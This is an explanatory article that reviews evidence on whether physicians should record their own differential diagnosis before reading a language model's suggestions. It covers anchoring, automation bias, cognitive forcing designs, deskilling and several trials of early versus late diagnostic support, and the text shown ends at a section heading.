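# Whether physicians should write their own differential diagnosis before consulting a language model

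## How physicians reach a diagnosis and where a language model enters

A differential diagnosis, or differential, is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood. Physicians have always drawn up such lists from memory, textbooks and talks with colleagues. Many now also consult a large language model such as ChatGPT, a computer program trained on enormous amounts of text to answer written requests. The model's list is often good but sometimes wrong, and a physician who reads it may pick up its errors along with its good ideas. One proposed safeguard is for physicians to write down their own differential before looking at the model's. Whether this protects patients or only makes physicians slower to take good advice depends on how physicians reach a diagnosis and when they see the model's list.

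### From a complaint to a ranked list

If a 61-year-old man with high blood pressure walks into an emergency department with chest pain, the physician will think of a heart attack before the patient has finished describing the pain. It is normal to form a hypothesis this early. In the 1970s, researchers had physicians and students think aloud while they examined people trained to play patients. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* recounts that the physicians formed one or a few hypotheses early and then gathered information to confirm or refute them. The students followed the same procedure, but the physicians had better hypotheses.

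Those early hypotheses guide what the physician asks and which tests they order. A physician who suspects acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle that includes heart attacks, asks whether the pain spreads to the left arm and orders an electrocardiogram (ECG) and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. One who also considers pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, asks about a swollen calf. Only a physician who thinks of aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery, is likely to ask whether the pain was sudden and tearing and to compare the pulses in both arms. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (National Academies, 2015) describes how the clinician takes each condition on the list, works out what the history and examination would show if the patient had it, and checks whether they do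 show it, so a condition missing from the list is not checked this way.

In the invented case, the physician does ask, and learns that the pain came on suddenly while the man was lifting a suitcase and that it runs through to his back. The blood pressure in his left arm is 30 points lower than in his right. His ECG shows slight changes and his troponin is a little raised, which fits a heart attack but can also happen with a torn aorta (aortic dissection). The physician's list began as heart attack, pulmonary embolism and acid reflux. It is now aortic dissection, acute coronary syndrome and pulmonary embolism. A CT scan shows the dissection.

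Schönbeck, Björkelund and colleagues (2025), in *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome*, reviewed 630,275 emergency visits in southern Sweden and found 98 patients with an aortic dissection or a closely related condition. Emergency staff initially missed the diagnosis in 16 of them, and gave seven of those 16 a working diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome. The median time to the right diagnosis was 19 hours in the missed cases and two hours in the others. Mistaking a dissection for acute coronary syndrome is dangerous even apart from the delay, because early treatment for acute coronary syndrome includes two anti-clotting drugs, which can kill a patient with a dissection, according to *Development and validation of identification models for aortic dissection*.

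Physicians make many diagnoses without listing alternatives. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* describes most reasoning in general practice as intuitive: experienced doctors often recognise a pattern before they analyse it, and some turn to explicit hypothesis testing in complex cases. Requiring physicians to write a differential first therefore adds a step that many of them skip when a case looks easy.

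### What the model returns

A model given a typed summary of a case returns a ranked list of diagnoses with reasons. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that offered five diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps. For the man with chest pain, a model that had only the notes from the first ten minutes, before anyone had measured the blood pressure in both arms, might put acute coronary syndrome first and cite his age, blood pressure and ECG as reasons. Each reason would be sound, but the diagnosis would be wrong and nothing in the wording would show it.

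A language model generates its reply one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far, and the procedure is the same whether the resulting sentence is true or false. One physician in Everett's trial noticed that the output described a patient as having a fever, although the case description gave a temperature of 99.6 °F, below the usual US threshold of 100.4 °F. When the physician objected, the model immediately produced a correction and an explanation of why the distinction mattered. Everett and colleagues also observed that the system produced different diagnoses for different physicians who had entered the same case.

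*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) holds that fluent explanations make a model's output more credible to its readers. That is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested it directly. Explanations can also help physicians because, as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out, a stated reason gives them something to verify. A physician who reads "the ECG suggests a heart attack" can check the ECG.

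### Who goes first

In the clinician-first order, the physician records a diagnosis or differential before seeing the model's output, and may then revise it. In the model-first order, the physician sees the output before recording anything. Everett and colleagues randomised physicians between these orders, which they called "AI as second opinion" and "AI as first opinion" respectively. Their clinician-first physicians worked up each case with ordinary reference sources, pasted the case and their own answers into the system, read the reply, and then had to keep or change their answers. Software can enforce this order by withholding the model's list until the physician has typed an answer. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, meaning a feature that makes users think before they can see or accept the machine's answer.

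Some systems fit neither order because they make suggestions throughout a consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family physicians talk to simulated patients. In the assisted consultations, software transcribed the conversation and displayed a differential, questions to ask and examinations to perform, which it updated with every answer the patient gave. A physician working this way never records an independent judgement. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) makes the same distinction between "serial" use, where the physician diagnoses first, and "concurrent" use.

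It also matters how much the physician knows when the list appears. Early support is a list of possible diagnoses shown before the physician starts gathering information, and a few trials have tested it. Late support comes after the physician has gathered the information and given a diagnosis. Most experiments cannot separate the effect of this timing from the effect of reading order, because they use written vignettes, which are patient cases that researchers prepare to test diagnosis under controlled conditions. A vignette of the man with chest pain would give the blood pressure in both arms whether or not the reader would have thought to measure it.

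### Anchoring, automation bias and premature closure

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one has seen or given. In the clinician-first order, the likely anchor is the physician's own answer. For example, a physician who has written "heart attack" might blame the low reading in the left arm on a badly placed cuff. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* explains the term with a similar case, in which a clinician first judges a dissection to be a likely heart attack. In the model-first order, the anchor is the top line of the model's list. Another person's label can also be an anchor, and *Three Cases of Biliary Disease Presenting With Chest Pain* describes a patient who arrived at hospital labelled "suspected ACS" (acute coronary syndrome), whose doctors were then slow to recognise the rising enzymes that pointed to the bile ducts.

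Automation bias is following a machine's output when one's own knowledge or the case findings should have led one to reject it. Here the physician has measured blood pressure in both arms and knows that the difference suggests dissection, but moves dissection down the list because the model ranks acute coronary syndrome first. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) call adopting a wrong output an error of commission, and missing a problem because the system did not flag it an error of omission. The physician would make an error of omission if the model's list left out dissection and the physician therefore never considered it. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a machine's advice as one facet of automation bias, though a physician can also anchor without a machine.

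Premature closure is settling on a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives. For example, a physician sees the ECG, decides on a heart attack, and never asks how the pain began or compares blood pressure in the two arms. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, lists anchoring and premature closure as a single bias. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, gives the common view that premature closure is a bias in its own right. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, the experiment Norman was commenting on, argues instead that it results from the confidence a physician attaches to an early, biased hypothesis. In that experiment, misleading information shortened the time students spent on a case only when it came early. If that account is right, a wrong list from the model at the start could cut the search short, but so could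 the physician's own wrong first guess, and writing that guess down might not help.

### How studies keep score

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the physician's first-ranked diagnosis is correct. Top-3 accuracy is the share in which the physician's list of up to three diagnoses includes the correct one. A physician who lists acute coronary syndrome, pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection, in that order, gets the chest-pain case wrong on top-1 but right on top-3. Cusacovich and colleagues made top-3 their main outcome because their consultations ended before any advanced tests, and the whole list would guide which tests came next. Standalone accuracy is how often the model is right with no physician involved.

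Some researchers grade the reasoning as well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians named three diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders awarded one point for each plausible diagnosis, up to two each for its supporting and opposing findings, and up to two each for the final diagnosis and the next steps, for a maximum of 19. A thorough physician who lists the three chest-pain conditions, sets out the evidence on each correctly and orders the CT scan, but names acute coronary syndrome as the final diagnosis, earns at least 17 points, or 89 percent. A terse colleague who writes only the correct diagnosis, "aortic dissection", earns 3 points, or 16 percent. Top-1 accuracy would give the terse physician full marks and the thorough one zero.

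A rubric score and an accuracy rate are therefore different quantities, even when both are percentages. Everett and colleagues used the same 19-point rubric, and their abstract reports diagnostic accuracy of 75 percent for physicians with conventional resources and 82 and 85 percent for physicians with the model. These figures are average shares of rubric points, not shares of patients correctly diagnosed. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a top-3 accuracy of 37 percent for unassisted physicians, which can't be compared directly with Everett's 75 percent because the two studies measured different things. Goh and colleagues avoided the confusion by reporting the accuracy of the final diagnosis separately.

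A good model may make too few mistakes to study, so researchers often plant errors in its output. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. This design can closely measure how readers respond to wrong suggestions, but not how often a model will make them in a clinic, because the researchers chose the error rate. Rosbach and colleagues instead used a working image-analysis program that made its own mistakes, on about half the images.

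### Measuring influence

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure influence with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the physician first puts the chance of dissection at 10 percent, the model's estimate is 50, and the physician settles on 30, the weight given to the advice is (30 − 10) / (50 − 10), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. If the advice equals the initial estimate, the weight is undefined. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners judging cancer risk with an AI system gave its advice an average weight of about 0.54. People typically move only about 0.3 of the way towards advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that 0.5 is a reasonable weight for well-meant advice that is independent of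 one's own estimate. But the formula doesn't measure whether the advice is correct, so moving halfway towards an error also scores 0.5.

Because a diagnosis is a category, a physician can't move partway toward a model's answer, so researchers count how often physicians switch answers. Uptake of right suggestions is the share of cases in which a physician who would have been wrong switches to the model's correct answer, and uptake of wrong suggestions is the share in which a physician who would have been right switches to its incorrect one. In the clinician-first arm of Bentegeac's trial, physicians who started with a wrong answer and then saw a correct suggestion switched to a right answer in 85 of 178 cases. Of 69 answers that were right at the start, one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The 69 appear to include cases where the model was also right and could not have misled the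 physician, so the risk per wrong suggestion was probably higher than 1 in 69.

The measured rate at which a program misleads physicians can depend heavily on the denominator. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the help of an image-reading program, which was wrong in 120 of them. Their final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of the 120, but in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the program. The other 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong. Those 12 are 0.2 percent of all the assisted diagnoses and 10 percent of the wrong predictions. At most 39 of the 120 unassisted diagnoses can have been right, so the 12 are also at least 31 percent of the cases in which the program was wrong and the pathologist had been right without it.

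Agreement is the weaker measure, but sometimes researchers have no other. In the Cusacovich study, suggestions appeared continuously, so the researchers had to infer adoption from matching answers. A match does not prove adoption, because physicians who never saw the wrong suggestions gave the same wrong diagnosis in 39 percent of those cases after adjustment. Researchers face a similar problem when physicians consult the model first and leave no earlier answer on record. To learn who would have been right without the model, researchers need a comparison group or a separate reading of the same case by the same physician.

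The two uptake rates, together with how often the physician and the model are each right, determine how accurate the pair will be. The dispute over order therefore depends on whether writing a diagnosis first lowers the uptake of wrong suggestions, and how it affects the uptake of right ones, when both orders are compared on the same kinds of cases and with the same model.

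## The case for writing one's own differential first

Supporters of writing the differential first expect physicians to accept fewer of the model's wrong suggestions. In the case of the man with chest pain, suppose a physician types "aortic dissection, acute coronary syndrome, pulmonary embolism" and then reads a model's list with acute coronary syndrome at the top. The physician can see that the two lists differ on the leading diagnosis, which is a reason to go back and measure the blood pressure in both arms again. A physician who reads the model's list first has nothing to compare it with. Acute coronary syndrome fits the ECG and the troponin, so they may accept it without noticing that they had been leaning towards dissection.

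Supporters also worry that reading the model's list first will narrow the search for a diagnosis, since the conditions a physician has in mind largely determine which questions they ask. A physician who starts from the model's five diagnoses will probably spend the consultation choosing among them, and may miss a sixth that they might have thought of on their own. Keeping the physician's own differential on file also lets a supervisor check afterwards whether the physician dropped a correct diagnosis after reading an incorrect one from the model.

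For this argument to work, physicians and the model must sometimes err on different patients, but physicians don't have to be better than the model. In the lung pathology study, most of the program's errors were on cases that the pathologists had also got wrong on their own. In those cases, the pathologists had no correct diagnosis to defend, whether they made their own before or after seeing the program's.

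### Anchors and discounted advice

The worry about the model's list comes from research on anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below it, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. If an obviously irrelevant number can shift a judgement this much, a diagnosis that comes with plausible reasons presumably can too.

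People who already have an answer of their own, by contrast, usually stay much closer to it than to someone else's estimate. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) calls this egocentric advice discounting and describes it as a very robust finding. One explanation, according to *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012), is that people know the evidence behind their own opinion but not the evidence behind anyone else's. Because a language model gives reasons, physicians may discount its advice less than they would a bare number.

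Supporters of writing first want to use this tendency to stick with one's first judgement as a protection against bad advice, but the protection is only partial. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 48 percent of the way from their first judgement to the advice when the adviser's description suggested high quality, and 37 percent when it was neutral. They still moved 32 percent of the way when it suggested low quality.

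### Two experiments with other kinds of AI

Two experiments that predate ChatGPT tested the idea directly, though neither involved a language model or a human patient. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the answers of 199 US adults recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, designed to identify the right ingredient three times out of four, offered suggestions with explanations.

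Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, and others worked without AI. The rest used one of three cognitive forcing designs. In the first, they answered on their own, then saw the suggestion and could update their answer, much as a physician would who wrote a differential before consulting a model. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

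When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those with a forcing design and 49 percent for those with no AI. Forcing reduced the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 percent. It therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. But the three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first is better than waiting half a minute. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people who wait form a hypothesis anyway.

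Forcing also barely raised accuracy across all the meals, from 56 percent without it to 57 percent with it. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, those averages imply that participants picked the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time without forcing and 67 percent with it when the suggestion was correct. These figures are rough because the published averages are statistically adjusted, but they suggest that forcing made people somewhat less likely to accept good advice as well as bad.

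Participants rated the forcing designs 2.95 for complexity on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 for the simpler designs. They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though those differences could be due to chance. The participants who liked and trusted their system most tended to do worst when it was wrong.

The benefit also varied between participants. Buçinca and colleagues split them by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the upper half, forcing cut the share who followed a wrong suggestion about the ingredient from 77 to 57 percent. In the lower half, the share fell from 50 to 37 percent, which was not statistically significant, although these participants did pick the right ingredient more often. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, only the upper half clearly improved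 when the AI was wrong. If physicians differ in the same way, requiring a written differential may help least the physicians who are reluctant to write one.

Experts may behave differently from people doing a 15-minute online job. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an image-reading program's findings together with the X-ray. The other eight had to record their own reading before seeing the program's findings, and could then revise it.

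When the program flagged a finding, radiologists who had seen its output from the start marked the finding as present 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who had read the X-ray first. The program displayed a flag whenever its confidence reached 60 percent, so comparing findings just below and just above that threshold tests the effect of the flag itself. Radiologists who saw the output from the start marked 20 percent of the findings just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it. For radiologists who read first, the figures were 25 and 40 percent. The program's confidence was almost the same on both sides of the threshold, so much of the increase probably came from the flag.

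This looks like the anchoring that supporters of writing first want to prevent, but it had little effect on accuracy. On findings where radiologists usually agree, those who read first were right 66 percent of the time when the program was wrong, compared with 62 percent for the others, a gap well within the margin of error. When the program was right, those who read first were slightly less accurate, at 94 percent compared with 96 percent. Overall accuracy was 90 percent for those who read first and 91 percent for the others. Nearly all of the difference in agreement came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have taken more care over the critical findings regardless of the order.

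The experiment gives less support to the claim that visible disagreement prompts a second look. The eight radiologists who read first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or about 5 percent of those on which the program disagreed with them. When they had marked a critical finding that the program had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent in the other group, though with so few radiologists both figures are uncertain. They found the program useful on 17 percent of images, compared with 36 percent in the other group. Their resistance may have been partly justified, since about half of the program's flags were false alarms by the majority vote of an expert panel. Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds per image, so reading first did not take longer.

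Later trials with language models suggest that physicians revise more readily. In the clinician-first arm of Bentegeac's trial, physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to a right one after nearly half of the correct suggestions. A handful of written diagnoses may be easier to reconsider than 33 yes-or-no judgements, and a written reply offers more information to consider than a red triangle. When Everett and colleagues randomised physicians to consult GPT-4 either first or after making their own assessment, the groups' average scores differed by only three points.

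### Keeping the skill in practice

Writing a differential before consulting the model might affect future patients, even if it makes no difference to current ones. A physician who always reads the model's list first gets little practice at producing a differential, and may be less able to produce one when the model is unavailable or wrong.

The best-known evidence for this worry comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible polyps during the examination. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, they compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without the software, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent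 of the later ones. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect might explain some of the fall.

By contrast, a Norwegian trial found no clear evidence of deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the software and 27.2 percent afterwards. Inexperienced ones went from 31.9 to 36.3 percent. Neither change was significant. But three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

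The two results may be compatible. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software for other patients when they performed the later unassisted examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may decline during use and then recover, but that recovery would not help a hospital that never intends to stop using the software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported better quality measures in later colonoscopies by endoscopists who had trained with the software, though the study included only six people.

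It is uncertain how much of this carries over to diagnosis from text. Finding a polyp is a visual search, and Pedersen and colleagues mention evidence that endoscopists move their eyes less when the software is running, which might explain the Polish result. A physician reading a typed case recalls and weighs possible diseases, an ability these studies did not measure. The software also marks polyps while the endoscopist is looking, so neither study compared making a judgment before seeing the AI's output with making one after. The studies therefore address whether skills fade with AI use, but not whether writing a differential first would preserve them.

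Schultze and colleagues come closer to testing whether answering first helps. In their first experiment, 189 people estimated distances between European capitals, and some of them saw another person's estimate after giving their own. Across three such experiments, people who had received good advice later made better first estimates of new distances. A physician who commits to a differential and then reads a better one may learn in the same way. But everyone in these experiments answered first, so the results can't show that people learn less when they see advice before answering.

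For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 general practice trainees in Germany between March and June 2026. The trainees typically described forming their own view of a case and then asking a language model to check or challenge it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Another said that a hospital doctor can ring a senior colleague, while a trainee alone in a practice is more inclined to ask the model.

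Eleven of the 17 worried that relying on models could weaken independent or critical thinking, and one thought their own memory was already getting worse because they could look everything up. Another pointed out that they need enough knowledge to notice when an answer is wrong. If so, losing skill is also a safety problem, because a physician who has lost that knowledge can't catch the error, even with a draft in front of them.

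The interviews show that forming a view before consulting a model is workable in ordinary practice, which a laboratory trial can't show, but they are weak evidence that doing so protects anyone. Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that trainees may have described their habits as more careful than they are, and three admitted that a model's output had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. A view kept in one's head is also a looser commitment than a written one, because nobody can check it later. Nine trainees mentioned false security, and one described feeling it when the model suggested the same idea they had, though a shared idea can still be wrong.

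### When the physician's own answer is the anchor

The main objection to writing first is that physicians can anchor on their own draft, just as supporters fear they will anchor on the model's list. Tversky and Kahneman showed that people anchor on their own unfinished work. They gave school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. Students who saw the numbers in descending order, starting with 8 × 7 × 6, gave a median answer of 2,250. Those who saw them in ascending order gave 512. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently worked out the first few steps and adjusted too little from there. A physician who writes "heart attack" after a few minutes with a patient may likewise adjust too little from that first diagnosis.

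Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel measured how much accuracy people lose by sticking to their first answer. In their first study, students estimated the calories in 20 foods, saw five other people's estimates of each and then gave a final answer. A second group saw six estimates without learning what the food was, so they had no basis for an opinion of their own. Their final answers were nevertheless more accurate, off by 66 calories on average, compared with 76 for the students who knew the food. The students who knew the food kept their first answer in more than half of cases and were also more confident.

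Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel then repeated the study without asking anyone for a first estimate. The students who knew the food were again off by 76 calories and the others by 66. Knowing enough to form an opinion apparently made people discount the advice, whether or not they had stated that opinion.

This second result weakens both the objection and the case for writing first. A physician who has heard "sudden chest pain" already has a hypothesis, so hiding the draft box will not make them open-minded. Writing the hypothesis down may also add little to the resistance that an unwritten hunch already provides. But Fogliato and colleagues found some effect of order among experts reading images, so the calorie result may not hold for every task.

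Calorie estimates also benefit from advice in a way that diagnoses don't, because several people's guesses can be averaged so that their errors partly cancel out. A simple average of the six estimates was off by only 55 calories. A physician can't average a dissection and a heart attack, but can add the model's suggestion to a written list without crossing anything out, so stubbornness should do less harm to a differential than to a single final diagnosis.

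Supporters can also defend the stubbornness itself. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, accepts that people in these experiments would do better if they took more advice, but argues that they bring habits from a world where trusting too much can be very harmful. The advisers in the calorie study were other participants trying to answer correctly. A physician facing a fluent, confident and mistaken model has more reason to hold back. Whether holding back helps depends on how often the model is wrong when the physician is right, and a general habit of discounting advice can't adjust for that from case to case.

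A more selective safeguard would require physicians to address a disagreement with the model when one appears. Fogliato and colleagues propose asking radiologists to justify in writing any disagreement with a confident program about a critical finding, or bringing in a second radiologist. Their proposal was for people who see the program's output from the start, but the same rule could apply after a physician has written a draft. A physician who had put dissection first would then need to note that the blood pressure difference between the arms persisted on a repeat measurement. One who had written "heart attack" and then saw dissection on the model's list would have to explain why the pain running through to the back didn't matter.

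## The case for seeing suggestions before forming hypotheses

Writing first can only protect a physician who has already noticed the important findings. Suppose the physician seeing the man with chest pain settles on a heart attack without asking how the pain began or comparing the blood pressure in both arms. They write "heart attack" and give the model a summary that lacks both findings, so it probably puts acute coronary syndrome first as well. The two answers match, but both are based on the same incomplete history and exam.

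Supporters of early suggestions conclude that a physician's own first idea is a more dangerous anchor than a program's suggestions, and that physicians must see those suggestions before they start to test that idea. If a list of possible causes appears as soon as a patient mentions chest pain, the physician sees "aortic dissection" while there is still time to ask about it. Offering suggestions later also relies on physicians to know when they need help. In a trial at children's clinics, junior doctors looked at the advice of Isabel, a program that suggests diagnoses, only about 2 percent of the time.

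### How much the first idea matters

In *The Role of Physicians' First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers*, Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues measured how closely physicians' final diagnoses follow their first ideas. Ninety UK family physicians questioned simulated patients online, while a researcher on the phone displayed the answers. Three of the six patients had a persistent cough, constipation or back pain that could mean cancer but had a more common explanation. The physicians thought aloud about two of these three patients, and the researchers noted whether they mentioned cancer after reading a short description and before asking any questions.

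Physicians who mentioned cancer at that point later included it in their diagnosis in 62 percent of consultations, compared with 25 percent for those who had not. They also asked more questions about cancer, and these extra questions accounted for 29 percent of the association. Kostopoulou and colleagues suspect that much of the rest came from how physicians interpreted the answers, since tiredness or slight anaemia is easy to explain away when cancer has not come to mind.

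But the physicians who thought of cancer were not randomly assigned to do so. They may have known or worried more about it, and might have diagnosed it anyway. Researchers have to supply the first idea themselves to test whether it affects the diagnosis.

### Early and late lists in England and Greece

The same group did this in a trial published in 2015. They randomised 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England to three groups, all of which diagnosed the same nine simulated patients. Three had chest pain, three had abdominal pain and three were breathless. In every case, a more common condition could explain some of the symptoms. For example, one patient had a pulmonary embolism that resembled a chest infection, and another had ovarian cancer that resembled irritable bowel syndrome. The GPs read a short description, asked for any further information they wanted, and named the most likely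 diagnosis.

The control group had no help. The early-support group read the description and the complaint, then had to look at a list of possible diagnoses for at least 20 seconds before asking their first question. They could reopen the list at any time. The late-support group questioned the patient and submitted a diagnosis and a plan before seeing a list, which left out conditions that their questions had already made unlikely. They could then ask more questions or change their answer.

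The late-support group therefore worked in the clinician-first order. Until the list appeared, they were in the same position as the control group, so any benefit had to come from changes they made afterwards.

GPs diagnosed 63 percent of cases correctly in the control group, 69 percent with early support and 65 percent with late support. The odds of a correct diagnosis (correct answers divided by wrong ones) were 1.31 times as high with early support as in the control group, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.03 to 1.66. For late support the ratio was 1.10, with a range of 0.88 to 1.37, which includes no effect. If the six-point gain from early support is right, GPs would need to see the early list for about 17 patients like these to get one more diagnosis right, though the true number could be anywhere from 9 to 146.

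The trial is weaker evidence that early support beats late support. The researchers compared each with the control group but did not compare the two directly. They differed by four percentage points, about the same as the margin of error on each figure. Late support may have helped a little, and nothing in the result suggests that answering first made GPs less accurate than they would have been with no list.

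In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians* (2015), Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Greek family physicians. The odds ratio for early support compared with control was 1.67, and 1.40 when they pooled the two countries. In both countries, physicians in the late-support group rarely changed their diagnosis after seeing the list. This is a problem for the case for writing first, because a safeguard against bad advice is hardly worth adopting if it also makes physicians ignore good advice.

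However, the late lists were in random order and gave no argument for any diagnosis, so physicians had little reason to change their answers. A physician who has settled on a chest infection and then sees pulmonary embolism on such a list learns only that it is possible. A language model ranks its suggestions and gives reasons, and the physicians in Bentegeac's trial changed their answers more readily. Late support from a model may therefore work better than these lists did.

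The GPs had also read the patient's age, history and complaint before they saw the early list, so the list probably arrived after they had formed a first hypothesis but before they had stated it or begun to test it.

### Consultations with actors

The group then built the early list into the software that many GPs use for patient records, and in 2017 reported a test with actors as patients. Thirty-four London GPs each saw 12 patients in ten-minute appointments in a mock consulting room. When the GP entered the complaint, the software listed possible diagnoses for a patient of that age and sex, with the common ones first, and reordered them as the GP recorded symptoms.

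The GPs' working diagnosis was right in 49.5 percent of consultations with their ordinary records and 58 percent with the list. Their working or alternative diagnoses included the right one in 59 and 68 percent, respectively. The researchers found no significant increase in the length of consultations or the number of tests with the list, and the actors were about equally satisfied with both kinds of consultation.

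This design is weaker than that of the randomised trials, because the GPs always used the new software in their second session, an average of 11 days after the first. The researchers chose this order so that experience with the software could not affect the unaided session. But the GPs might have done better the second time anyway, once they were used to the actors and the setting.

The researchers checked for such a practice effect by looking for improvement from one patient to the next within each session, and found none that was statistically significant. But their best estimates were that the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 10 percent with each patient in the first session and 13 percent in the second. If a 10 percent rise continued over the six patients that separate the two sessions, the odds would grow by a factor of 1.1⁶, or 1.77. That is more than the factor of 1.41 that the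 researchers credited to the software, so their check can't rule out practice as the explanation.

*Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?* (Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney, 2021) compared the notes that these GPs made in the two sessions. Without the list, the GPs mostly recorded findings related to their final diagnosis. With it, they also recorded findings relevant to other conditions, as one would expect if the list had widened their search. But the software required GPs to record findings during the consultation and displayed symptoms to tick under each diagnosis. GPs entered about 12 coded items per patient with the software and fewer than two without it, so easier note-taking may explain part of the difference. In the English trial of 2015, early support had no detectable effect on how many questions GPs asked or how long they took, although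 they may have asked different questions.

### When a list confirms the first idea

In 2022, members of the group reported three online experiments on how early suggestions might affect reasoning. They expected a list to make physicians less certain of their first idea, and so more likely to look further and change their minds. This mostly did not happen.

In the first experiment, 194 UK family physicians read two short case descriptions, gave a diagnosis for each and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. For one case, they then saw a list of about 20 suggestions. After they read further, ambiguous information, their certainty fell by 0.99 points with the list and 0.72 without it. They changed their diagnosis in 50 percent of cases with the list and 47 percent without it. Either difference could be due to chance.

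In the second experiment, 248 physicians could ask for up to seven further findings, which the researchers had written to favour no particular diagnosis. Physicians rated these findings as supporting their own diagnosis slightly more strongly after seeing a list of diagnoses than without one. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suspected that physicians felt reassured because they had found their own diagnosis on the list.

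The researchers therefore ran a third experiment with new participants and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. These physicians changed their minds more often than physicians in the second experiment whose list included that diagnosis (odds ratio 2.14). It was not clear that they changed their minds more often than physicians who had seen no list.

These results do not support the idea that early lists work by lowering physicians' confidence. However, the experiments were a poor test of early support, because the physicians had to type a diagnosis before seeing the list. The cases also had no single right answer, so the experiments could not measure accuracy. The researchers suggest that stating a diagnosis and a level of certainty so early may have made physicians less willing to change, which would be another reason to show the list sooner. The reassurance effect, if it is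 real, would be harder to avoid, because a physician who has silently thought of a heart attack will find it on almost any list of causes of chest pain, whenever the list appears.

### Programs that came in after the physician's answer

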